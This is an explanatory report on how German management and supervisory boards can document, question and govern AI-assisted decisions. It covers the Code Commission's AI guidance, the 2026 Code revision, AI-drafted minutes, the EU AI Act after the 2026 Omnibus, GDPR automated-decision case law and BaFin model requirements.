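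| Board's own estimate | Target alone: €27 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.02) = €386 million. Savings of €3 million: €43 million. Contract: just under €3 million. Total: about €431 million |
| Objection | The sales director would pay €450 million, because savings of €5 million would raise the total to about €460 million |
| Reasons | The target has grown by 1.9% a year since 2016, and nobody could say why it should now grow by 3% forever. The board counts only €3 million of savings because nobody has yet asked the supplier about lower prices |
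| Decision | Recommendation rejected. The finance director may offer up to €420 million, subject to the supervisory board's consent. Four votes to one, with the sales director against |

A real record would name the people and attach the underlying documents. Software could fill in the rows down to the output, but people would have to fill in the rest. In 2036, a judge could recalculate the €431 million with a pocket calculator, even if the tool no longer existed.

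The record lets the directors show which facts they had and how they assessed them at the time, though it does not prove that they decided correctly. They could still show this if a competitor bought the target they had turned down and doubled its profits.

The objection is worth including because it shows how much depended on the disputed €2 million of savings, which would have made the target worth slightly more than the price. A critic would attack the decision on this point, and the record already contains the board's answer.

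Few decisions need a full-page record. If a manager uses AI to compare three offers for office furniture, a saved copy of the comparison and one sentence about the choice should be enough.

### What breaks traceability

Staff should save the AI's output when they receive it, because repeating the query later may give a different answer. They should keep every run they made for the decision. If they file only the last of five answers, it may look as if the directors had the question repeated until they got an answer they liked, even if the first four were merely incomplete.

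The model may also no longer be available, because suppliers regularly replace their models. They sometimes keep the same product name, so the name alone may not identify which model produced an answer. Staff should note the exact version, if the supplier discloses it, and any settings that affect the result, such as whether the model could search the internet. If the company built its own forecasting model, staff can archive it with its data and reproduce the forecast years later. This is usually impossible with a supplier's model, so the saved output is the only evidence of what the model produced.

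According to KPMG Law, AI tools often store results only for a short time. The analyst should export the prompt and the answer on the day of the query, because the board may not meet until weeks later.

A private account creates a larger gap in the record, because the company has no access to it and loses the history when the employee leaves. Confidentiality is another reason to avoid such accounts. The Code Commission says supervisory boards may use chatbots available on the market only for general, non-confidential questions. It also notes that staff surveys regularly find more AI use than the management board hears about, and concludes that the management board should provide secure tools. This seems more promising than a ban alone, because an analyst with a deadline and no approved tool has a strong incentive to use a private one.

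AI use is hardest to trace when it happens several levels below the board, as when the analyst's market estimate reaches the supervisory board without a label. The management board can require staff who pass on a decisive figure to state where it came from and whether AI produced it. The rule should cover only figures and conclusions that matter. If staff had to declare every AI spelling correction, every paper would carry the same declaration and the directors would learn nothing from it.

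Directors can test such a rule before a major vote by picking the three figures that most affect the result and asking staff to trace each one to a document, a calculation or a saved output. If staff can trace a figure only to an "internal estimate", the board still has time to find out more.

### The costs of recording everything

Directors may be tempted to save everything, since gaps in the evidence count against them. A 2026 article on Mondaq describes how this can backfire for US boards. Besides the approved minutes, a company may accumulate searchable word-for-word transcripts, unverified AI content and full prompt histories. Directors who know this may speak less openly.

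A director might ask a language model, "What happens to the project if the permit never arrives?" The question is sensible, but a lawyer could later present it as proof that the director did not expect to get the permit. In a German liability case, the company that sues usually also holds the records, so a former director's opponent may have every saved prompt from the start. Directors would be worse informed if they avoided such questions, but they can protect themselves by making sure the record shows how they dealt with the risk, for example by making the investment conditional on the permit.

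US courts have already ruled on the confidentiality and preservation of AI records. In United States v. Heppner, in February 2026, a federal court held that the confidentiality covering lawyers' work did not protect documents a defendant had created with a public AI tool without instructions from a lawyer. Another court protected the AI queries of a person representing herself. In a copyright dispute, a court ordered a large AI provider to preserve all chat logs, including chats that users had deleted, except those of customers with business contracts or agreements that the provider would store nothing.

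German civil courts do not order the broad pre-trial disclosure that is common in the United States. However, a German company can be sued in the United States, and it may use the same AI providers as US companies.

Confidentiality and data protection are also reasons to save less. Section 93(1) AktG obliges management board members to keep the company's secrets, and an archive of prompts about planned takeovers would be valuable to a competitor or a hacker. Prompts about employees contain personal data, which the company may keep only as long as it needs them.

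The US advice to record little does not fully apply in Germany, because German directors have to prove their own care. A workable compromise is to keep the decision record and every AI output that reached the people who prepared or made the decision, including unfavourable ones, for the whole limitation period. Staff can delete exploratory chats and rough drafts on a fixed schedule. The Mondaq article recommends such a schedule because deleting files when trouble appears can look like destroying evidence. Deletion should stop automatically as soon as a legal dispute is likely.

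### Minutes drafted by AI

The Code Commission counts drafting minutes among the routine tasks for which a supervisory board can start using AI. Usually the software records the meeting, transcribes it and condenses the transcript into a draft. This saves the minute-taker work, but legal duties arise as soon as recording begins.

The German data protection association GDD (2026) explains that even temporarily storing audio to convert it into text counts as processing personal data. A tool that deletes the audio immediately afterwards therefore still needs a legal basis. Section 201 of the Criminal Code also protects privately spoken words, so nobody should record a board meeting without permission from everyone present.

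According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the Bavarian data protection authority considers employees' consent often invalid, presumably because they may not feel free to refuse. This could affect employee representatives on a supervisory board and managers who present to it. Where consent is invalid, the company has to rely on its legitimate interest in the transcript and justify why it needs one. It must tell participants in good time about the tool, its purpose and any storage, and give them a practical way to object.

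According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, a legitimate interest is generally not enough for job interviews, disciplinary hearings or individual staff meetings. Supervisory boards interview candidates for the management board and discuss dismissals, so they would be wise to switch the software off for these items.

A longer GDD (2026) guide to AI minutes, published in June, includes an "emergency stop" for participants who object and a template for an agreement with the works council. It also covers AI assistants that outside participants bring to video meetings. If one joins a board meeting, a supplier unknown to the company could receive a full transcript, so the chair should check the list of participants before the discussion starts.

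The other risk is a draft that reads well but is wrong. The law requires a record of the substance of the discussion, and software may judge what was important by how long people spoke. In the takeover meeting, the sales director might talk about the market for twenty minutes, while the finance director takes ten seconds to ask whether anyone has contacted the supplier. A summary could easily leave out that question, even though it decided the matter. The draft could also turn "we could assume 2%" into "the board agreed on 2%", or link two points with a reason that nobody gave.

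The minute-taker should keep brief notes of objections, decisive questions and reasons, and compare the draft minutes with them. Board members should read the draft within days, while they still remember the meeting. By signing the minutes, the chair becomes answerable for them, whether a person or an AI tool drafted them.

Once the members have approved the minutes, the company has to decide what happens to the recording. The data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026) has described a sequence for town councils that boards could copy. The council's staff produce the recording, the transcript and the draft minutes in turn, and then delete all three. Until then, only a few people, such as the minute-taker and a deputy, have access, and there are rules for objections to the minutes. Town councils have their own legal basis for this, which does not apply to companies. A board should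 delete the files only after the deadline for objections has passed, because until then the recording is the quickest way to settle what someone said.

If the members do not want a recording, the minute-taker can write notes by hand and have an approved AI tool turn them into draft minutes. This avoids the problem with section 201, but the notes still contain personal data and confidential information, and the draft can only be as complete as the notes.

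## German guidance and board practice

Supervisory boards approve or reject plans that others have prepared, and they depend on those people for most of their information. They have to find out how the management board used AI in its proposals and also govern their own use of it.

### Questioning a proposal

In the sample record, the management board rejected the AI tool's value of €500 million for the takeover target. It estimated about €431 million and now wants the supervisory board's consent to offer up to €420 million. The record gives reasons only for the growth rate and the savings. The discount rate of 9% still comes from the tool, and nobody has justified it. At 10%, the target's value falls to about €378 million, and it is worth €420 million only if the buyer's required return is below about 9.2%. Supervisory board members might overlook the unjustified rate because management rejected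 the tool's valuation, but they could discover it by asking which of the remaining numbers came from the tool.

By consenting to the offer, the supervisory board would make its own business decision, for which it needs adequate information. The Stock Corporation Act gives it some ways to get more than the management board has already provided. Under section 90(3), the supervisory board can demand a further report at any time. A single member can also demand one, but only to the whole board. Section 111(2) lets the supervisory board inspect the company's books and records and commission an expert for a specific task. It could ask for the saved prompt and output, or have an outside valuer examine the 9%.

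Supervisory board members are unlikely to use these powers if they do not know that AI was involved. If the management board already makes staff label decisive figures that came from AI, the supervisory board could ask for the same labels in every proposal that needs its consent.

### When members use AI themselves

Section 111(6) AktG forbids supervisory board members from delegating their tasks. Someone else may hand in an absent member's written vote under section 108(3), but the member must have decided how to vote. An AI tool that finds a contradiction in the board papers helps the member decide, but a member who lets the tool choose the vote and merely passes it on has in substance delegated the task.

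Section 116 AktG requires members to keep confidential reports and deliberations secret, and section 404 makes it a crime to disclose company secrets without authorisation. A member who uploads a meeting pack to a personal chatbot account may breach the section 116 duty even if nobody at the supplier reads it.

The risk is less obvious when the tool is secure but belongs to another company. Many supervisory board members have a main job elsewhere. If the finance director of a car maker sits on a supplier's supervisory board and summarises its papers with the car maker's approved AI system, the supplier's plans end up on a customer's servers. The supplier can prevent this by giving members its own tool, but then it must settle who can see their prompts. For example, a member who asks about grounds for dismissing the chief executive would not want the chief executive's IT department to read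 the question.

### What the Code Commission asks for

The Code Commission wrote its guidance on AI because people had asked it what role the technology should play in supervisory boards. According to its review *Work of the Commission in 2025*, a working group brought in experts and favoured a gradual approach because of the initial hurdles. After the guidance came out on 11 September 2025, the group reported positive feedback from academics and practitioners, and the Commission decided to treat the text as a "living document".

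The Code Commission sets out five requirements for using AI. The first is a sound legal basis. Supervisory boards must meet the same standards as when they obtain information in any other way, including data protection, confidentiality and the bans on discrimination. They must also follow the EU AI Act and the company's internal guidelines. The internal guidelines could cause a problem, because the management board usually writes them. If they barred all AI analysis of monthly reports, the supervisory board could not examine the management board as closely. The supervisory board should therefore decide itself which rules apply to its work.

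The second requirement, on ethics, is that the management board should write clear rules for AI across the company, consulting employee representatives where appropriate. The supervisory board monitors this and can add guidelines for itself. The Commission names fairness and acceptance by society as standards but does not explain how to measure them.

The Commission's third requirement is technical. Supervisory boards often have very limited access to data, so their AI systems should suit the information they do have and ideally draw on tools the company already uses. The systems should also show how they reach their results in a way people can follow. Using the company's tools saves money and keeps documents inside the company, but it does not make the supervisory board less dependent on management, because a tool that searches only the files management has released will not find a report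 that management left out.

The fourth requirement is that AI must improve the board's work. The Commission considers the initial costs modest compared with the possible insights, but warns that AI systems make mistakes and depend on their training data. It says the supervisory board as a whole and each member must question the results, and that they remain ultimately responsible. If one member runs an analysis and presents it at the meeting, the others cannot leave the checking to that member.

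The fifth requirement is governance of the board's own use of AI. The Commission lists clear rules, defined areas of application, comprehensible documentation, named people in charge and openness about what AI contributed to the overall assessment. These rules should fit the company's general AI governance, and the supervisory board can put them in its rules of procedure. The Commission leaves the wording to each board. A short version could read:

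- Members may use the AI functions of the board portal to search and summarise meeting papers. They may not enter confidential papers into any other AI tool.
- Anyone who relies on an AI analysis in a meeting says so and names the passage in the papers that supports it.
- The management board and its staff have no access to members' prompts.
- Nobody uses AI to record or transcribe discussions about appointments, pay or dismissals.
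- The chair of the audit committee reviews these rules once a year and reports any problems to the full board.

Although its text encourages supervisory boards to analyse more, the Commission also says that they do not need the same level of detail as the management board. An AI system with access to every order and invoice could tempt members to run the business themselves, which is the management board's job. But a board that sees only summaries cannot tell what they omit. A sensible compromise would be to work with condensed reports but be able to look at the underlying data when a particular figure raises doubts.

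### From summaries to AI agents

The Commission describes three stages of use. In the first, AI takes over routine tasks, such as summarising documents, recognising text, drafting minutes and organising files.

In the second, it serves as an "intelligent magnifying glass" that searches long documents, finds patterns and anomalies, and compares key figures. It draws mainly on the history of the supervisory board's own work. For example, a member could ask how often management has postponed the opening of a plant and what reason it gave each time. Comparing the answers from six meetings over three years would take a person an afternoon. For comparisons with competitors, the Commission suggests adding press reports, financial statements and analysts' reports, which also give the supervisory board information that the management board has not selected.

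In the third stage, AI contributes to strategy discussions by simulating scenarios, looking for weaknesses and checking a plan's logic. The Commission mentions investments, locations, takeovers and supply chains. Before voting on the takeover, a member could use the tool to simulate the loss of the target's largest customer, and then ask management how likely that is. The scenario only has to be plausible enough to deserve an answer, so mistakes at this stage may do less harm than at the first stage, where members may read a faulty summary instead of the original.

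The Commission expects AI agents to become more important. It says they need particularly clear aims, control points and decision logic, but does not advise against using them. Suppose an agent compares each monthly report with the annual plan. Its aim could be to find large deviations in orders and cash. Its decision logic could be to raise an alert when orders are more than 10% below plan for two months running. The control point would be the chair, who decides whether to ask the management board about the alert. Without that control point, the agent might email the sales department directly. Employees would have to guess whether the supervisory board had asked the question, and the management board would learn of it late or not at all.

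The March 2026 edition also describes four ways to obtain a suitable system. Boards can use the AI functions of established boardroom software, buy from a specialised start-up, have the company develop its own system, or combine existing software with additional AI components. The Commission advises larger and more strictly regulated companies to consider start-ups with particular care. In-house development offers more control but brings costs and governance requirements. It may also put the management board's staff in charge of a tool for monitoring that board. Boardroom software is practical because it usually already contains the confidential papers.

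### What changed between the two editions

The Commission does not mark its changes, so readers have to compare the September 2025 edition with the March 2026 text themselves:

| Subject | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Not discussed | Progress within months in some areas, so boards must keep reassessing AI |
| EU AI Act | An example of future regulation | An example of existing regulation |
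| The three stages | Each builds on the one before | No strict order; boards use them in parallel |
| Level of detail | Not discussed | Supervisory board needs less than the management board |
| Who must question AI results | The whole board and each member who uses AI | The whole board and every member |
| AI specialists on the board | Not required, but can add real value in some companies | Not required |
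| Employees' unofficial use of AI | Not discussed | Management should provide secure tools; the supervisory board monitors this |
| Ways to obtain a system | Not discussed | Four models |

Dropping the fixed order of stages makes the guidance more realistic, since a supervisory board facing a takeover bid may need a scenario analysis long before it has agreed on how to draft its minutes with AI. A board also can no longer use the order as an excuse to avoid more demanding uses until it has mastered summaries. But the order had a benefit, because members could learn a tool's typical mistakes on tasks where errors are easy to spot.

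The wording on responsibility now includes members who never use AI. This probably adds nothing to their legal duties, since members who approve a proposal must inform themselves anyway. But it makes it harder for a board to treat AI as a matter for only a few enthusiastic members.

In 2025, the Commission contrasted AI with finance, where the law does require experts. It also argued that explaining AI to a supervisory board was not fundamentally different from explaining financial models or complex legal questions, and mentioned that a model can seem like a "black box". The new edition omits the comparison with finance and the black-box remark. The Commission still demands a shared basic understanding, which members can acquire through training, outside expertise or tools that explain and provide context.

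The Commission rewrites the guidance without marking what is new, so a board that models its rules on it should save the edition it used. Otherwise nobody may be able to show later what the guidance recommended at the time.

### The 2026 revision of the Code

While updating its guidance on AI, the Commission was also shortening the Code. The draft it published on 5 August 2026 would delete all or part of 13 of the 66 recommendations and suggestions, simplify five or merge them with others, and turn two recommendations into suggestions. The Commission added no new ones, so AI did not get its own recommendation. Its chair, Clara Streit, said companies that comply with the current Code would also comply with the new one.

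The Commission's treatment of sustainability suggests why it left AI out. The current Code recommends that the supervisory board's skills profile include expertise in sustainability. According to Haufe's *DCGK-Reform* (2026), the draft drops this recommendation because the Commission does not think the Code should list individual kinds of expertise. A recommendation on AI expertise would contradict that principle. Companies can still show AI knowledge in the matrix of members' qualifications, which the draft keeps.

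Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, who teach at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, criticised the draft on 10 August. They wrote that it barely develops the Code's content and deals inadequately or not at all with the further professionalisation of supervisory boards, for example on strategy and AI. They want the Code to say that supervisory board members should train regularly and that the company should pay a reasonable share of the cost, but they do not propose a recommendation on AI itself. They justify the training proposal partly with AI, cybersecurity and geopolitical risks, and point to the French and British codes. They also want to keep the recommendation to form committees, because digitalisation, AI and international rules are making the work more complex.

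The Audit Committee Institute, which is associated with the accounting firm KPMG, takes a milder view in *Änderungsvorschläge zum Deutschen Corporate Governance Kodex veröffentlicht* (2026). It welcomes the absence of new burdens but suggests that a revised Code could do more to help companies deal with current challenges.

The argument for keeping AI out of the Code is that the Code changes slowly. Its current version dates from April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, whereas the Commission revised its AI guidance after six months. A detailed recommendation on AI tools might be out of date before most companies had declared whether they followed it. Training would remain useful even if the tools changed, so this objection does not apply to it. The 2022 Code already recommends that companies support members' training and report on it, so the critics' proposal would mainly shift the expectation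 from the company to the members.

A planned deletion could make boards' use of AI harder to see. Recommendation D.1 currently asks supervisory boards to publish their rules of procedure on the company's website, and the Commission suggests that these rules could include provisions on AI. The draft would drop the recommendation to publish because the Commission believes publication does not in itself improve governance. Haufe's *Corporate Governance Kodex soll verschlankt werden* (2026) predicts a further decline in publication once companies no longer have to explain why they keep their rules private. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger object that publishing takes hardly any effort and shows how the board organises its oversight.

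The recommendation on internal controls remains, with clearer wording. The management report should describe the main features of the control and risk management systems, whether or not they relate to accounting. An AI system that releases payments or sets prices probably belongs in that description if it poses a large enough risk. Investors may therefore learn more about how a company controls its AI than about how its supervisory board uses AI.

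The consultation closed on 4 September, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version in autumn 2026. Until the Federal Gazette publishes it, companies declare their compliance with the 2022 version.

### What supervisory boards do in practice

Practice already varies, according to the Code Commission. Some supervisory boards avoid standard summary functions because they do not want AI-generated questions to fill their meetings. Others regularly use AI to examine selected topics in depth.

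The first group's concern is reasonable, because a language model can produce 50 questions about a meeting pack within a minute. If ten members each send theirs to the management board, its staff will spend days answering questions that nobody wanted to ask. But avoiding summaries does not solve this, since members can generate questions without them. It would be better to let members use AI freely to prepare and expect them to ask only questions whose importance they can explain. They should probably drop a question if they cannot say what would follow from the answer.

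The second approach suits the supervisory board's role better, because members choose a topic that matters and look at it closely. It also gives them time to read the original documents. But the board examines only what it already considers important, so it might study a planned acquisition in depth and miss a growing problem with an old product.

Outsiders can see little of how supervisory boards use AI, because boards need not disclose whether they use it. A company could mention it in the supervisory board's annual report to shareholders, in published rules of procedure or in its account of members' training. Training records show that members heard about AI, and rules of procedure show that they agreed on limits, but neither shows whether an AI analysis changed anyone's mind about a proposal or whether anyone found an error in the analysis. A sentence such as "the supervisory board discussed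 artificial intelligence in depth" usually refers to the company's AI strategy, not to how the members themselves work.

On 16 October 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom announced a guide to recognising, managing and covering AI risks, under the title *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026) ("Who is liable when AI makes a mistake?"). Its opening examples are an AI system that produces a wrong forecast and one that triggers a faulty payment. People can check a forecast before they act on it, so the supervisory board should ask who checked it. An automatic payment may go out before anyone looks at it, so the board should ask what limits management set beforehand, such as a maximum amount and a list of approved recipients. Insurance may cover part of the loss in either case, but it does not settle whether the directors acted with due care.

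### Questions for the management board

The supervisory board can ask most of the following questions without any technical knowledge. For a minor proposal, the first two may be enough.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which figures or conclusions that decide this proposal came from AI? | The specific figures, the tool and the department that used it. "None" is a good answer only if someone asked the departments |
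| What did you change or reject in the AI output? | A concrete example with the reason, or the checks that confirmed the output if nothing changed |
| Which assumptions still come from the tool? | A reason from outside the tool for each important one, and the point at which a change would reverse the decision |
| What did you want the result to be when you asked? | The original prompt, whether management already favoured the plan, and all the runs, including unfavourable ones |
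| Which alternatives did you examine? | At least one serious alternative and the option of doing nothing, both assessed by the same method |
| Who tested the analysis without having an interest in the project? | A named person whose pay or reputation does not depend on approval, and what they found |
| Did anyone on the management board disagree? | The objection and the majority's reply, in terms the dissenting member would accept |
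| What will AI decide after we consent? | The limits on each system, the transactions that still need consent, and the person who can stop it |
| How will we notice if the analysis was wrong? | One or two measurable signs, a date for checking them and a plan for responding |

In the takeover case, the third question would show that the 9% rate had not been explained. A poor answer would be that 9% is the usual rate. A good answer might be that the company's own shareholders and lenders require 8.5% on average, that the target is somewhat riskier, and that the purchase is no longer worthwhile at a rate above about 9.2%. The members could then discuss whether half a percentage point is enough to cover the target's extra risk.

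Supervisory board members might also conclude that a margin of 0.2 percentage points is too thin for an estimate of this kind. The board could then refuse consent or agree only to a lower maximum price. At €400 million, for example, the purchase would still be worthwhile with a discount rate of up to about 9.6%. To conclude this, the members would need to do some simple arithmetic and get an honest answer from the management board about where the 9% came from.

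Management needs time to answer such questions properly. If members send them a week before the meeting, staff can find the original prompt, ask the departments and test a different discount rate. If a member first raises them just before the vote, the finance director will have to answer from memory. The supervisory board should then postpone the decision if the deal allows it, or consent on condition that management gives a satisfactory written answer before anyone signs.

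## EU and financial-sector rules on human review

Company law applies to every decision a board takes. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) add duties mainly when a decision affects individual people, such as job applicants, employees or borrowers. Banks and insurers must also follow their supervisor's rules on models, even when a model concerns only the institution itself.

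### Which decisions the rules cover

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recruitment, workforce management, creditworthiness checks, and pricing in life and health insurance, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the employment category includes promotion, performance evaluation and dismissal. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

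| Decision | AI Act's high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Article 22 GDPR | Supervisor's model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a competitor or choosing a plant site | No | No | No |
| Closing a factory | No | No | No |
| Using an AI ranking to select who loses their job | Yes | If the ranking in effect decides | No |
| Appointing a management board member from AI-ranked candidates | Probably | If the ranking in effect decides | No |
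| Introducing automated consumer lending at a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approving a bank's model of its own capital needs | No | No | Yes |

One project can involve both kinds of decision. For example, closing a factory is a business decision, but choosing which employees must leave is a decision about each of them. Even if the board never sees their names, the company still owes the duties, and the directors must make sure it meets them.

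Appointing a management board member is a borderline case because German law does not treat board members as employees. But Annex III also covers access to self-employment, so a supervisory board that uses software to rank candidates should expect the high-risk rules to apply.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026, days before the largest stage was due, the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

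| Provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Applies, in a milder version since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 5, prohibited practices | Applies since February 2025; two further bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26, duties of companies that use high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates |
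| Article 50, transparency | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has no practical effect before December 2027 |

**AI literacy** is the duty most likely to apply to an ordinary strategic decision, because it does not depend on the system's risk. Until July 2026, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who used AI for them. Article 4 now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and does not require them to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) concludes that companies should document their training but need not certify each person's competence.

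Article 4 of the AI Act covers staff and "other persons" who use AI on the company's behalf. Directors who use a company AI tool probably belong to the second group. Despite Article 4's milder wording, section 93 AktG still requires them to acquire the knowledge they need for their office. A company with a good training programme can satisfy Article 4 even if a director who skipped the training breaches the duty of care.

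**Human oversight** under Article 14 begins with the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the overseers must be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions,
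- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly, and
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness of automation bias is enough. They argue that the AI Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI. A recruiter who knows about automation bias may still accept an AI ranking if she has to review 300 applications by Friday, a deadline set by the employer rather than the provider.

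**Companies that use high-risk systems** ("deployers" in the Act) have their own duties under Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the official text. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at the workplace.

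The word "authority" matters most for boards. If a bank tells its loan officers that they may override the credit score but cuts their bonuses whenever they do, their authority is only formal.

Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. A company has five or ten years to sue its directors, so one that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act and still destroy evidence its directors would need to defend themselves.

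### Systems already in use

Many existing systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the type and model, so if a supplier sold the first copy of its recruitment software in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, a company that buys the same software in 2029 would also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

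Boards should not rely on this exemption for long, because suppliers of AI software often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could well count as a significant change. The exemption does not affect the GDPR, which the AI Omnibus expressly left unchanged.

### Who enforces the AI Act in Germany

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's federal network regulator, became the main supervisory authority for the AI Act on 29 July 2026. It also receives complaints from the public. Its powers come from the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which the Federal Law Gazette published on 28 July.

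The Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) supervises AI systems that regulated financial companies use in direct connection with their regulated business. This includes systems at banks whose general supervisor is the European Central Bank. BaFin therefore supervises a bank's credit-scoring system, while the Bundesnetzagentur presumably supervises its recruitment software, since hiring is not a regulated financial activity. Data protection authorities continue to enforce the GDPR, so a single system may have two supervisors.

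The German law also extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. If a board ignores an internal warning about a hiring system, the person who raised it may therefore report the problem to an authority.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 GDPR already applies to every company, however old its software is. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards permits them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

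In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice weakened companies' long-held assumption that a human signature at the end of the process kept them outside Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

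The court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges reasoned that borrowers would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank would count as the decision-maker but could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

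### What this means for a board that always follows a ranking

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to most board decisions, because it protects individuals. Even if the manufacturer's board picks the AI's top-ranked plant site all twenty times, only company law applies.

The same habit is riskier when the ranking concerns people. If a management board fills twelve senior posts a year from an AI ranking and has chosen the top candidate every time, a rejected applicant could argue that the ranking determined the outcome and the vote was a formality. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this case, because it concerned two separate companies and there is no comparable gap in responsibility within one company. But the result could well be the same. EU data protection authorities have long held that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and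 competence to change the decision.

The court did not set a percentage above which a company "draws strongly" on a score. Always choosing the top-ranked candidate is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the board failed to think for itself, since that candidate may have been the best each time. The board would need to show that its members read several applications, including some with low rankings, and compared them on grounds of their own. Occasionally choosing the second-ranked candidate for appearances would lower the rate of agreement but would not make the review better.

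If software reduces 200 applications to five, the other 195 applicants have been rejected before the directors interview anyone. To avoid an automated decision, the board must therefore place human review at the stage where the software rejects people. Alternatively, it can rely on one of the exceptions and offer rejected applicants a real review on request.

A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22. The AI Omnibus did not adopt that change.

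### What an explanation must contain

People subject to such automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 GDPR. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it.

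The court held that the company behind the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation might read, "With two years at your current address instead of three months, you would have passed."

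A company cannot withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case. Before a board approves a scoring system from an outside supplier, it should therefore check that the contract obliges the supplier to provide the necessary information.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc, this right may have limited practical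 impact because the GDPR's right overshadows it. However, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person really made with the help of AI. A manager who reads a candidate's file, considers the AI score and then rejects the candidate would be outside Article 22 of the GDPR but could fall under Article 86.

People probably cannot use Article 86 yet. A manual that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) published before the AI Omnibus amended the Act gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus did not change that date, because it postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections contain the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, so until that rule applies, there is strictly speaking no high-risk system for Article 86 to apply to. Article 111(2) also supports this reading, because it exempts the operators of existing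 systems from the Act as a whole.

The German implementing law already provides for fines of up to €50,000 if a company fails to give the explanation in areas such as employment and credit. The duty to explain does not yet apply under EU law, so authorities presumably cannot impose these fines yet. Companies would still do well to answer requests now, since many of the people affected can already demand an explanation under the GDPR.

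### What BaFin requires of banks and insurers

BaFin sets out what it expects of banks in its circular on minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk), which interprets the duty of proper business organisation in section 25a of the Banking Act. A revision in June 2023 added a module on models, AT 4.3.5, which also covers AI. The following account is based on the May 2024 edition (Circular 06/2024), which kept that module. BaFin revises the circular often, so a board should ask for the current text before it approves a policy on models.

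Banks must check that a model is suitable before they first use it and validate it regularly afterwards. They must ensure that the data are good enough and the results sufficiently explainable. If staff may override the results, the bank needs rules for overrides and must document the reasons. These rules leave a bank's board less freedom than Langenbucher would give other boards, which could in some cases rely on a good track record alone.

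Records of overrides also help with validation. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applications that the model would have refused. If 6% of these loans default, compared with 2% of those the model approved, the officers' judgment was probably too generous. If the rates are equal, the model may be refusing good customers.

Strict limits on when loan officers can override a credit score prevent arbitrary lending and make the model's performance easier to measure. But they also make the score more decisive, which brings the process closer to an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment. A bank can reduce this tension by allowing overrides only for reasons that the model does not take into account, such as a new employment contract, and giving officers enough time to look for them.

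European guidelines on lending, which BaFin incorporated into MaRisk in 2023, require a bank's management body to have a sufficient understanding of how the bank uses such technology in lending and of the technology's limits. Insurers that calculate their capital needs with an internal model must obtain BaFin's approval for it. The people who validate the model must be independent of those who developed it, and the insurer's directors must have an overall understanding of it.

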